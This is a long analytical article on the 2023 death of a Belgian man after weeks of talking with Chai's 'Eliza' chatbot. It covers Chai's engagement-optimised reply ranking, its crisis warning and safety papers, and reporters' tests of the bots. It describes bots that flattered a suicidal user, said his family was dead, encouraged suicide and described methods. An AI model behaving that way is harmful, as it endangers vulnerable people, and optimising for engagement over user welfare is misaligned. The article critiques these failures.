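# Chai's suicide safeguards after a Belgian user's death in 2023, and the tests that found them wanting

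## The death in Belgium and how the Chai app worked

Chai is a smartphone app on which people exchange written messages with fictional characters. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, writes all the characters' replies. William Beauchamp, a former quantitative trader, founded the app's maker, Chai Research, in Cambridge, England, in 2021 and moved the small company to Palo Alto, California, a year later. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a character called Eliza. The company added a crisis warning, a text with a helpline that appears when the system detects talk of suicide, but journalists still got the app's bots to describe suicide methods afterward.

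### Six weeks with Eliza

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, published on 28 March 2023, is based on a two-hour interview with the man's widow and on the chat logs, which she let the newspaper read. The newspaper called the couple Pierre and Claire. Claire said his death was recent but would not give the date.

Pierre was in his thirties, a health researcher and father of two young children. His employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate, but the results of his last publication disappointed him and he put the thesis aside. He began to read extensively about climate change, which became, in his wife's word, an obsession, and he withdrew from his family. By her account, he no longer believed that people could solve the problem and placed his hopes in technology, above all in artificial intelligence. He had also become very religious.

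When he began writing to Eliza, he told his wife that it was only an avatar from an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. Then she saw him typing more and more on his phone and laptop. She learned what the conversations contained only after his death, when the family found them saved on both devices. Her father had heard Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI specialist at Vlerick Business School, discussing ChatGPT on television. He wrote to De Ketelaere, who put the family in touch with the newspaper.

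According to La Libre's description of the logs, the bot almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning. It flattered him, never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries. When he worried about his wife and children, the bot answered that they were dead. It claimed that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that it would stay with him forever. The conversation later turned mystical, and Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. He told the bot of his suicidal thoughts, and it did not try to dissuade him, according to *We will live as one in heaven*, an English summary of the case by the Belgian news agency Belga.

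In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, Lovens (2023) asked De Ketelaere how she interpreted the logs. The first exchanges looked ordinary to her, but then the bot began using exclamation marks, grumbling about work and claiming to remember an earlier conversation. She inferred, mostly from the style, that a person was amusing himself with Pierre through the bot. She had also learned from the bot makers' online discussions that they could not type replies live and could only load samples of human dialogue into a bot beforehand. A simpler explanation for the style is that Chai had trained its model on fiction, in which characters exclaim and complain about their jobs. De Ketelaere also observed, more convincingly, that Pierre and the bot discussed suicide and the conversation carried on as if nothing had happened.

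### Whether the chatbot caused the death

Claire is convinced that her husband, Pierre, would still be alive without Eliza. The psychiatrist he saw from time to time agrees, La Libre reported. Their opinions carry some weight because they both knew him.

Pierre had gone through a difficult period about a year earlier, long before he came across the chatbot. Claire had pressed him to go to the emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him and prescribed no treatment. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a reader's English translation of an article in the newspaper De Standaard, also mentions a history of psychological difficulties.

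This earlier crisis shows that he was vulnerable before he met Eliza, so he might have died without it. But he had also come through a bad period without it, and a tireless, agreeable conversation partner might have the most effect on a vulnerable man. The duty psychiatrist's decision is weak evidence too, because it was a single assessment made a year before, and the public knows of it only through Claire's memory.

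One case cannot decide between these readings. Saying that the chatbot caused the death means that Pierre would have lived if he had never opened the app and everything else in his life had stayed the same, which nobody can observe. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because deepening despair could have led to both the hours he spent with Eliza and his death. Selection is also a problem, because among millions of users of any app, some will die by suicide in a given year whatever the app does, and the public hears about those whose relatives find the logs and speak to a newspaper. La Libre gave no diagnosis and printed only fragments of six weeks of messages.

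The logs support a narrower claim, that Pierre told the bot he was thinking of suicide, the bot kept agreeing with him, and nothing in the app interrupted the conversation. That would have been a serious fault in the product even if he had lived.

### The app in early 2023

Eliza was a persona, a character that someone makes by giving a shared language model a name, a description and an opening message. The people who made personas were mostly ordinary users. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) described the controls, which let a user write the bot's first message, list facts for it to remember and add a prompt to shape new conversations. Users made personas such as "your goth friend" and "possessive girlfriend". Many personas shared one base model, the language model that writes the replies, and differed only in a few lines of text.

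The company had arrived at this arrangement by trial and error. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, a January 2025 podcast interview, Beauchamp recalled that programmers had no interest in writing bots for the platform but consumers did. The company therefore gave consumers GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-source model from the research group EleutherAI, and let them choose each bot's name, picture and prompt.

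The app's default bot was called Eliza. The novelist Sheila Heti talked with it on Chai's website in the summer of 2022 and published the conversations in The Paris Review's *Hello, World! Part One*. Eliza's status line read "I love to listen and help", and it opened by asking what was weighing on her mind. In the first conversation, it insisted it was a human being with feelings. Just after Heti said she was not sad, it also asked whether she had thought about killing herself, and when she said no, it moved on to other topics. In the second, it told her it loved her.

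But the name alone does not identify Pierre's bot. In *Hello, World! Part Two*, published in The Paris Review, Heti describes coming across another Eliza, which a user had made and given the same picture. A search of the app in March 2023 found several more. La Libre did not specify which one Pierre had talked to.

Beauchamp told Vice that the app had 5 million users. He almost certainly did not mean daily users, since he said in the Latent Space interview that the app had about 100,000 of those around the end of 2022. De Standaard reported that the company had only a handful of staff. Users could send 70 messages a day for free, and the app pressed them to subscribe for €14 a month.

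Chai marketed the app with the slogan "Chat with AI bots", not as a mental health service. But Beauchamp knew that people had brought their troubles to it from the beginning. He told Latent Space that his early bots for news, recipes and jokes found no audience. The first bot to find one was a therapist bot that his sister had written while learning to program. Overnight it drew 20 users, who stayed for an average of 20 minutes. He concluded that people wanted someone to talk to who would answer at once and not judge them.

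### How the app chose a reply

In the same month as the newspaper's report, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how Chai selected what its bots wrote. Beauchamp was a co-author. Their stated goal was for a social chatbot to be engaging and entertaining, which they judged by whether people kept talking to it and came back.

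The researchers first adapted the base model, GPT-J, by training it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. When a user sent a message, the adapted model used the persona's text and the conversation so far to write four candidate replies, which differed because the model picks its words partly at random. A second, smaller model, called the reward model, scored all four, and the app displayed only the one with the highest score.

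The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, which the researchers had trained to estimate a probability. For a candidate reply r and the preceding conversation c, the score is

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, c),

where y is 1 if the reply is engaging and 0 if it is not. Everything then depends on where the values of y come from. Paying people to read and grade replies would have been slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues took the labels from what users did next. In the simplest scheme the last reply before a user stopped writing got a 0, and every earlier reply in that conversation got a 1. A second scheme used the button with which users could ask for a different reply: a reply that a user had rejected in this way got a 0. A third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The full dataset held 50 million partial conversations.

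Chai Research gave much the same account on its blog and added one more signal, whether the user had edited the bot's reply by hand. It said the app produced more than 70 million replies a day and that users asked the bot to redo about a fifth of them.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran A/B tests. They randomly assigned users to groups, gave one group the app without a reward model and the others the app with one, and compared the groups' behavior. According to the paper's abstract, conversations were up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of new users still using the app after thirty days, rose by more than 30%. One month-long test compared three reward models, each trained on a different label. The figures are changes relative to the group without a reward model.

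| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention result is solid enough, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, but the 70% figure is less so. The largest gain over the baseline among the detailed results is about 54%, from a test in which the researchers also used a differently trained version of GPT-J. They attributed about 37 points of that gain to the reward model. They also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the averages, because a few very long ones would have skewed them. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of some 531,000 conversations on the app ran past 500 messages, and 0.1% past 5,000. A man who wrote to a bot morning and evening for six weeks may well have had a conversation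 that long, which the averages would exclude.

None of these measures records whether a conversation helped the user. If a bot had persuaded someone in distress to stop chatting and call a friend, that reply would have ended the conversation, and under the simplest scheme it would have received a 0, the same as a reply that bored the user. Beauchamp described this principle to Latent Space: if the reward model predicts that the user will not respond, "don't bother sending it to the user".

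The paper does not establish that the reward model taught Chai's bots to agree with people like Pierre, because Irvine and colleagues did not measure agreement. A language model that receives a long, gloomy conversation will tend to continue in the same vein even without a reward model. Irvine and colleagues were already assigning users at random to different versions of the app, so they could have tested for an effect by counting how often the bots in each group went along with a user's despair.

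The paper also doesn't show that Pierre's bot ran on this exact system. Some users in the tests had no reward model, Chai had retrained its model several times, and without the date of his death no outsider can match his six weeks to a particular version. But Chai clearly did tune its model to be more engaging. Thomas Rialan, Chai's other co-founder, told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the company's own work. When De Standaard tried the app before the crisis warning was added, its reporters found a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off, but nothing that reacted to talk of suicide.

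## Chai's case: a warning within days and a safer model

Late in the week before La Libre published its report on Pierre's death, reporters at De Standaard sent Thomas Rialan, Chai's co-founder, a screenshot of a bot on the app urging them to kill themselves. According to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), Rialan gave Chai's first response, saying that the company meant its bots to be friends and that "the intent was never to harm people". He added that Chai was a very small team and worked hard to make the app safe for everyone.

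### What the founders told the press

A few days later Rialan sent the newspaper a screenshot of his own, showing a warning that urged users to contact an aid organization. He said that since Monday, 27 March, the bots had been displaying it when a chat mentioned suicide.

La Libre's report came out the next day, with a separate article on the founder's reaction. Belga, which did not name the founder, quoted him as saying that his team was "working to improve the safety of the AI". The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* (2023) gives the message that the app would from then on send to people with suicidal thoughts: "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

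William Beauchamp told Vice, in an article published on 30 March, that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature as soon as it heard about the death. He said a company with millions of users sees every kind of human behavior, and that Chai was trying to minimize harm while giving people as much as it could from a model "that they can love". Some users had asked to marry the AI. The company told the news site Insider that the feature was reaching all users "today".

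These dates are consistent if Chai switched the warning on for some users on 27 March and for the rest later. Chai often gave different groups of users different versions of the app, so a staged release would have been normal, but none of these statements describes one. The 27 March date is also less certain because it appears in one English translation of De Standaard's article but not in the other, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. A tester who saw no warning that week may therefore have had a version of the app without it, or may have had the warning and failed to trigger it.

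In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, published about a week after La Libre's report, Verheyden (2023), a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, still described referral to suicide prevention services as a guardrail "missing today". He was writing about chatbots in general and did not mention trying Chai's app, so his remark is poor evidence that the release had stalled.

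It is also unclear when Chai first heard of the death, and without that date "the second we heard" means little. Verheyden wrote that he and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks before La Libre published, but they had put their questions to the family's intermediary. The earliest recorded contact with the company is De Standaard's screenshot from its reporters' own experiment. If that prompted Chai to act, the warning took about three days.

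### What the warning was supposed to do

Beauchamp told Vice that when anyone discussed something that "could be not safe", the app would show a helpful text underneath, just as Twitter and Instagram did. He sent Vice a picture of the feature, in which a user asked a persona named Emiko what it thought of suicide and Emiko answered, "It's pretty bad if you ask me", with a suicide hotline.

An app can show a fixed text next to the conversation without changing how the language model behaves. Beauchamp did not promise that the bots would refuse to give harmful content, or that the app would check each reply before showing it, pause the chat or alert a person. He also did not say whether the user's message, the bot's reply or either would trigger the warning.

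Emiko's answer in the picture was harmless, and the user's question contained the word "suicide", so this was about the easiest case to detect. A system that looks for particular words could easily miss Pierre's talk of sacrificing himself. To judge the warning, an outsider would need to know what share of messages about suicide trigger it, and the founders gave the press no such figure.

Still, Chai had a reasonable case. Three days is fast for a company with a handful of employees. Rialan (spelled "Rianlan" by Vice) could have blamed EleutherAI for the model, or the user who had written the persona, but he accepted in that interview that Chai was responsible for the bots' manner. De Standaard's reporters had pointed out that most social networks refer suicidal users to a specialized service, and Chai added the same kind of referral.

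The speed also counts against the company, though. If so few people could build the warning in a few days, they could have built it a year earlier, and Beauchamp already knew that people brought their troubles to the app. Pierre Dewitte, a KU Leuven researcher who helped file complaints against Chai, argued in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that makers of these chatbots release them without considering the risks, then patch those risks one by one when the press or a regulator applies pressure. He cited Chai's round-the-clock work on the warning as an example. He also quoted Beauchamp's admission on Reddit that the small team had "not thought about" privacy. That remark was about personal data, not suicide, but it makes it easier to believe that nobody at Chai had planned for a suicidal user either.

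### A safer model that kept more users

The company's other argument came from its own research. Chai judged its bots by whether people kept talking to them, as its engagement paper had described in March 2023. If safer bots drove users away, the company would have a standing reason to neglect safety. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, April 2023) reported that safer bots need not drive users away. Beauchamp and Rialan were among the co-authors.

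The researchers built five systems from GPT-J, assigned separate groups of new users to them, and compared thirty-day retention. Three of the systems had learned from users' edits of the bots' replies. To measure safety, the researchers collected 10,000 replies from each system and ran them through an automatic classifier, which gave each reply a threat score between 0 and 1. The safety score of a system is

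S = 1 − (1/N) Σ G(yₙ),

where yₙ is the nth reply, G(yₙ) is its threat score and N is the number of replies. A score of 60% therefore means that the average threat score was 0.40. It does not mean that 60% of the replies were safe.

| System | How Chai made it | Safety score | Retention at day 30, compared with the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-ai-base-u | GPT-J with further training on novels | 50.5% | – |
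| chat-ai-base-s | The first system with further training on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| chat-ai-safe | chat-ai-base-s with further training on safe user edits only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| chat-ai-unsafe | chat-ai-base-s with further training on all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| chat-ai-unsafe-mod | chat-ai-unsafe with a moderation layer that rejects unsafe replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

In the first three rows, safety and retention rise together, and Lu and colleagues presented those rows first, in their own table. The fourth row breaks the pattern, because the least safe of the five systems kept more users than the safest. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that learning from users' edits may have raised retention more than safe design did. That seems right. Each step in the first three rows added training as well as safety, so those rows don't show which one raised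 retention. Filtering the edits also left chat-ai-safe with fewer to learn from.

The last two rows are the best comparison because they use the same underlying model and differ only in the moderation layer. With the layer, the safety score rose by 16.5 points and retention by 6.9 points. This is the paper's strongest evidence for Chai's position, and it supports checking the model's output, which is a stronger safeguard than the text Beauchamp had described to Vice.

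The strength of this evidence depends on group sizes and margins of error, which Lu and colleagues left out. The margin on retention in the engagement paper was 4.5 points. A gap of 6.9 points would exceed that, but might not exceed the margin for smaller groups. Lu and colleagues' paper also shows signs of haste, giving the average reply length as "X tokens", an unfilled placeholder. Its data from five systems cannot show that the best safety level for retention lies between 62.2% and 70.2%, as the researchers concluded, because the systems at the two ends of that range also had different training.

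The paper dates from April and reports thirty-day retention, so the users it covers must have joined by the end of March at the latest, and probably earlier. The experiment was therefore almost certainly under way before La Libre's report, and it was not a trial of the crisis warning. The timing also suggests that Chai could already reject a bot's reply before a user saw it, at least for one group of users, at about the time it chose to put a warning beneath the reply instead.

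### What "safe" meant in the April paper

Lu and colleagues wrote that human grading would cost too much, so they used two automatic tools as proxies for safety, one to filter the training data and another to score the finished systems.

The filter was OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an online service that checks text for prohibited content. Lu and colleagues listed its categories as hate, threatening hate, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence and graphic violence. They did not list self-harm, although Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had announced eight months earlier, in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, that the endpoint assessed whether a text "promotes self-harm". The omission may be a mistake. If Chai used the endpoint's overall result, self-harm would still have counted. But if it used only the listed categories, a passage that encouraged suicide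 could have stayed in the "safe" training data unless it was also hateful, sexual or violent.

Self-harm is also hard to cover well. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), the technical paper behind the endpoint, the same OpenAI team found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts it sampled. The team could find hardly any public examples to learn from, so it had a language model write some. When the free endpoint launched, it was for text from OpenAI's own models and did not support monitoring of other companies' traffic, so Chai, whose replies came from GPT-J, could not simply have run its live chats through it.

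The second tool, toxic-bert, produced the safety scores in the table and has a plainer gap, since none of its labels covers self-harm. It is a classifier from the project Hanu describes in *Detoxify*, and it was trained on Wikipedia comments with six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Labelers were told to call a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. That definition would probably not cover Eliza's flattery, which did not drive Pierre away. Hanu warns that the classifier will probably mark a comment with swear words as toxic regardless of intent, so a persona that swore while begging a user to call a doctor could score badly.

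It is fairly safe to infer that the scores in the April paper are a poor guide to how the five systems would have treated a suicidal person. A bot that crudely told a user to die might well be scored as threatening or insulting, and a model that produced less abuse might do so less often, but gentle agreement with a despairing user probably would not register at all. Lu and colleagues could have checked this by giving each system a set of messages from people in crisis and having a clinician read the answers. The scores are also odd at face value. The first system's average threat score was about 0.5, which would make its typical reply as likely to be toxic as not, and the researchers did not comment on it.

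*Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) later treated suicide as a separate detection task, in which a model flags content and a human moderator reviews it. OpenAI now separates self-harm in general from a person's stated intent and from instructions. Its newer classifier is weakest on instructions, scoring 0.673 where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.841 for self-harm and 0.826 for intent, according to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*. Even a current filter might therefore let through some replies that give instructions, which are the ones that matter most.

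### The June safety framework

In June 2023 the company described its safeguards as a whole in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). The paper set out three principles: safe content, robustness, and the ability to trace what the system had done.

Under the first principle, Chai screened each new persona before other users could find it. The system fed the persona thousands of conversations from the app's logs, collected its replies and ran a safety classifier on them. Chai discarded any persona the classifier rated insufficiently safe. A similar filter blocked unsafe pictures. For robustness, the company often retrained the base model on recent chats and used people's ratings and suggested replies to update the reward model. For traceability, it logged every conversation on a private server, so that staff could look up the full exchange when a user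 reported a reply. It also reviewed some of the logs periodically.

Screening personas is sensible, since a user can write a cruel character in a few lines. But it could miss a persona that is dangerous only to suicidal people if few of the replayed conversations involve self-harm. If talk of self-harm were as rare on Chai as in OpenAI's sample, 5,000 random conversations would include about two such conversations. Chai's users may have raised the subject more often, and the company could have deliberately selected conversations about it, but the paper does not say that the company did. It also does not identify the classifier or the score at which a persona failed.

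To show that the framework worked, Lu and colleagues counted words. They compiled a dictionary V of words that are "not safe for work", matched to OpenAI's categories of hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The score for a day is

s = (1/N) Σ 1(wₙ ∈ V),

where N is the number of words in all conversations that day, wₙ is the nth word, and 1(wₙ ∈ V) equals 1 if the word is in the dictionary and 0 if it is not. The score is thus the share of words that the dictionary contains, and although the researchers called it a safety score, lower is safer.

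The measure can rate a dangerous reply as safer than a helpful one. Suppose a user complains of chest pain and a bot answers, "It is only stress, so stay here and talk to me." None of those words would be in the dictionary, so the reply scores 0, the best possible result. Another bot answers, "That could kill you, so stop typing and call an ambulance now." If the dictionary lists "kill" as a word of violence, one word in twelve counts against this reply, and it scores about 0.083. The same thing would probably happen with suicide, since a bot that urges someone to call a suicide hotline is likely to use the word, while a bot can agree that life is hopeless without using it. The measure also counts users' own words, so a person who confides in a bot makes the day look less safe however well the bot responds.

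The score is also too coarse to detect rare disasters. Lu and colleagues put the traffic at about 2 million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or about a billion words a day in total. If a thousand of those conversations each contained one more word from the dictionary, the day's score would rise by one millionth.

Lu and colleagues reported that the score fell markedly after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and concluded that their model was "safe to be deployed in real-world settings". The fall may well be real, and less abusive or unwanted sexual language would be an improvement for many users. But they compared scores over time, without the separate groups used in the April experiment, so changes in the users or their conversations could have contributed. Chai says it introduced the crisis warning in March 2023, the same month as the last update. The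 paper does not mention the warning or report how often the bots encouraged a suicidal user before or after that month.

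## The testers' case: the bots still described suicide methods

Journalists at three news outlets wrote to Chai's bots as a suicidal user might and reported the replies. De Standaard tested the bots shortly before the company introduced its crisis warning, and Vice and Insider shortly after. The journalists had only a few chats, but these are the main outside evidence of how the app behaved that spring.

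### The three tests

De Standaard's reporters created a bot named Shirley and told it about their negative feelings as if they were depressed. Shirley tried a few times to cheer them up, then suggested they quit their job. When they replied that this would not help, it suggested they become a criminal. They asked what sort of crime. Shirley proposed killing someone, added that killing themselves would be better still, and told them to go ahead if they wanted to die. The app showed no warning during this chat or the reporters' earlier chats about suicide.

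In the exchange that De Standaard printed, the bot brought up the user's death first, but the reporters played along and had chosen Shirley's personality. The article does not include the description they wrote, so readers cannot tell how much of the callousness came from the model and how much from the persona. The reporters do not mention asking for suicide methods. They ran the test no later than the week before 28 March, when Chai had no crisis warning, so it serves as a baseline for the two later tests.

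Chloe Xiang's article for Vice appeared on 30 March and included Beauchamp's announcement of the warning. When Vice tried the app, a bot still described ways to die by suicide. Landymore, in *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot*, an article for the technology site Futurism, identified the bot as Eliza and wrote that it explained the methods and, "in the same breath", urged the user not to use them. A check that looked only for encouragement of suicide could have passed this reply.

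Vice did not report whether the warning appeared under that reply. The legal paper *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites Vice for the claim that Eliza recommended forms of self-harm before the app displayed its "helpful text", but Vice's article describes no such sequence. Vice's test is therefore evidence about the bot's replies, but not about the warning.

Insider then reported on 4 April that it had tested Eliza and a persona named after Draco Malfoy, the school bully in Harry Potter. Eliza encouraged suicide and suggested methods. Across two tests, warnings appeared about a third of the time.

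| Test | Bot | What the tester wrote | Reply | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Standaard, before 27 March | Shirley, which the reporters made | Negative feelings, as a depressed person | Encouraged suicide | None |
| Vice, published 30 March | Eliza, according to Landymore | An explicit request for help to die | Described methods while urging the user not to use them | Not reported |
| Insider, 4 April | Eliza and "Draco Malfoy" | Messages about suicide | Eliza encouraged suicide and suggested how | About one time in three |

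### One warning in three

Insider's figure is a very rough estimate of the trigger rate, the share of messages about suicide that bring up the crisis warning. If the two tests included three such messages and produced one warning, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91%. With thirty messages and ten warnings, it would still run from about 17% to 53%. Insider did not publish the full chats, so nobody else can check which messages it thought should have triggered a warning.

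A staged release might explain some of the gaps if Insider ran its two tests on different accounts. But if it used a single account, a warning appeared there, so the account had the feature and the detector missed the other messages. Even one such miss would contradict Beauchamp's statement that the text would appear whenever "anyone" discussed something unsafe.

A trigger rate of one in three is more worrying because the misses were probably not random. A detector that looks for certain words will miss the same phrasing every time, so a person who always speaks of going to sleep or being at peace might write for weeks without triggering it. If the misses were random, someone who sent five messages about suicide would have only a 13% chance of seeing no warning.

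Accounts with and without the warning could both have received the answer that Vice got. The warning's slow release can therefore excuse a missing helpline number, but not Eliza's suggestions of suicide methods.

### What the critics said that spring

Mieke De Ketelaere, the AI specialist who had read Pierre's logs, told Lovens that as soon as the word suicide came up, the chat "should have stopped immediately or warned Pierre". A warning alone would have met this standard, and Chai built something close to that. By her standard, the fault in Insider's test was that some messages drew no warning. Vice's test suggests that her standard was too weak, because it would have allowed a bot to describe suicide methods as long as a helpline appeared underneath.

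She also made the broader demand that companies test chatbots before releasing them, just as they must test medicines for side effects before selling them. She complained that chatbot makers did the opposite. The three tests support her on this point, because the reporters found the faults using only the app and some questions that Chai's staff could have asked before releasing it.

De Ketelaere is less reliable on what kind of app Chai was. It was an ordinary product in the Apple and Android app stores, as *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), filed under Belgian consumer law, pointed out that June. She spoke of "the dark web" and of a community of developers, one of them calling himself "Pervert Bully", who toyed with fragile people. Such users may well have existed, since anyone could make a persona.

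KU Leuven researcher Pierre Dewitte told the Belgian newspaper Le Soir that the conversation history showed a lack of safeguards, which had led to "concrete exchanges on the nature and modalities of suicide", as Vice quoted him in English. If he was right, the Belgian user and the bot had discussed methods too, and the reporters had reproduced something that had already happened in a real conversation. Outsiders cannot verify his account, or his stronger claim that emotional dependence on Eliza had led the user to suicide.

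Both critics signed an open letter from KU Leuven on 3 April, together with Nathalie Smuha, Mark Coeckelbergh and Yves Poullet. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, the signatories argued that a person who behaved as Eliza did would have been guilty of inciting suicide and of failing to help someone in need, both punishable by prison. The comparison shows how odd it is that a product could do this without consequences, but it is weaker as a legal argument. Criminal guilt usually requires intent, and according to the same paper, it is hard or even impossible to prove that an AI system had any. The signatories also addressed the objection that people write harmful things to one another anyway. The difference is scale, since a single program can reach thousands or millions of people at once.

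The most widely quoted warning came from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, but she was talking about Koko, not Chai. Koko, a mental health nonprofit, had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people seeking support. In January 2023, Bender said in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that language models have no empathy and no understanding of the situation they are in, but their text sounds plausible, so people are likely to find meaning in it. She said that to put them into sensitive situations was "to take unknown risks". Vice reprinted the remark in its article on Pierre and made clear that it concerned Koko, but Landymore repeated it without that context.

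Her argument applies only partly to Chai. Koko offered its service as mental health support, while Chai sold entertainment. On the other hand, people supervised the messages that GPT-3 wrote for Koko, and nobody supervised what Eliza wrote to Pierre. The rest of Bender's comment, which Vice did not reprint, fits Chai better. She asked who is accountable when an AI makes harmful suggestions, and whether a company that runs such an experiment shifts responsibility onto the people who choose to use the system. Chai relied on its users even more, since they also wrote the personas.

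### Whether the reporters got what they asked for

Vice wrote near the top of its article that the app provided suicide methods "with very little prompting", and further down that it did so when "explicitly prompted to help the user die by suicide". The first phrase suggests that the bot almost volunteered the information, the second that the tester requested it. Both descriptions would fit a single blunt request. If that is what happened, the bot failed to refuse, but the testers did not see it bring up methods unasked.

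A defender of Chai could say that the tests prove little, because reporters looking for a failure will keep pushing until they find one, and hardly anyone opens a companion app to ask how to die. People in the industry had made a similar defense to De Ketelaere, saying that users trick chatbots into making mistakes. She dismissed this as self-protection and told Lovens that, as far as she knew, the chatbots were manipulating the users. Her reply addresses motives but doesn't settle whether the tests resembled real use.

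A person in crisis may ask a bot about suicide methods outright, as the testers did. Dewitte's description of Pierre's logs suggests this, as does a later case involving a different product. 404 Media's *ChatGPT encouraged suicidal teen not to seek help, lawsuit claims* describes a lawsuit in which Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their 16-year-old son, who died in April 2025. The complaint gives only the family's side, but it concerns months of the boy's own conversations, with no reporter involved.

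Research also suggests that ordinary users send such messages. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, in *Chatbots and Mental Health*, examined real conversations with two companion apps and found mental health crises in a "non-negligible minority" of them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a research review, reports that 37% of 3,200 mental health conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot contained crisis messages, which included talk of killing others as well as suicide. The share among all Cleverbot conversations would be much lower, because these 3,200 were all about mental health.

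In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated user described making suicide preparations without asking for anything, and a companion bot praised the preparations.

Vice's result is also worse for Chai in one respect because the request was blunt. Some testers get around a model's safeguards by disguising a request as fiction or spreading it over many innocent questions, but Vice mentioned no such trick. The bot answered a plain request for help to die, which is about the easiest message for a safeguard to recognize.

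The objection is much stronger as a point about how often the bots gave harmful replies. The same message could get a kind reply on one try and a dangerous one on the next. If 5% of replies to a message were harmful, a reporter who sent it twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, and an article might print only that reply. News outlets also have little reason to write about a bot that behaved well. De Standaard did mention Shirley's attempts to cheer the reporters up, but none of the three outlets published a count of good and bad replies.

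The same arithmetic weakens Chai's case when applied to its heaviest users. If only 1% of replies to messages about suicide were harmful, someone who sent a hundred such messages over several weeks would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. The true figure could be higher or lower, because replies within a conversation depend on what came before.

The evidence can look broader than it is because later writing repeats it. Landymore and *Manipulation and the AI Act* both relied on Vice's test, and the Belgian consumer complaint, which called Chai's safety measures insufficient, relied on press reports. Properly estimating how often the safeguards fail would require an experiment closer to the one in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages of varying explicitness to five companion apps and rated over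 half of the replies unhelpful or risky.

Self-harm would have come up in about 800 of Chai's roughly 2 million daily conversations if the rate matched the 0.04% that OpenAI found in its own sample. It is unknown how many of those users got an answer like the one Vice received, though Chai could have found out from its logs.

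## Where the two sides part: whether a warning is enough, and whether the repair lasted

Chai's founders had promised to show a helpline but had not promised safer answers, so reporters who still got dangerous answers contradicted them less than the headlines suggested. The two sides disagreed about whether showing a helpline below an unchanged answer was enough to fix the product. In later years, there was also a factual dispute about whether the helpline still appeared.

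### What a warning leaves in place

A crisis warning adds text next to the bot's reply. A refusal changes the reply, because either the model declines to answer or the app passes the user's message to another model that will decline. An output check examines the finished reply and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose users send 1,000 messages about suicide, and an unprotected model would answer 100 of them harmfully. The company's detector recognizes one in three messages about suicide, regardless of how the model would answer, and its filter catches four in five harmful replies.

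| Safeguard | What the app examines | Harmful replies that reach users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100 | – |
| Crisis warning | The user's message | 100, about 33 of them with a helpline | The user may trust the bot and ignore the helpline |
| Refusal, using the same detector | The user's message | About 67 | Indirect messages get through |
| Output check | The bot's reply | 20 | Some replies are dangerous only in context |

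Even a perfect detector would not reduce the number in the second row, because it would put a helpline under all 100 harmful replies without removing any. But the warning and the refusal depend on the same detector, so once Chai could recognize a message well enough to add a helpline, it could also have withheld the model's answer.

Chai had a decent reason to prefer showing a helpline message to refusing: after a false alarm, the message is a small nuisance to someone writing a murder mystery, but a refusal ruins the story. Chai handled about 2 million conversations a day in 2023, so a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones would interrupt about 20,000 a day, many of them fiction.

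Checking the chatbot's replies avoids much of this problem, because a harmless reply can pass even when the user's message looks alarming. Chai was well placed to do this because its system already wrote four candidate replies to each message, so it could have dropped a dangerous one and shown the best of the rest. Its April 2023 paper had also tested a moderation layer that rejected unsafe replies. But a filter that sees only the reply will miss some of the worst cases. It could approve "That sounds peaceful" as a reply to someone planning to die, because the same words would be harmless in a conversation about a holiday. Chai would have had to check each reply together with the conversation before it. OpenAI has since built something similar for ChatGPT, giving the model short summaries of earlier safety-related context and training it to calm the user, refuse to give details or suggest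 something safer.

### How both sides can cite the same trigger rate

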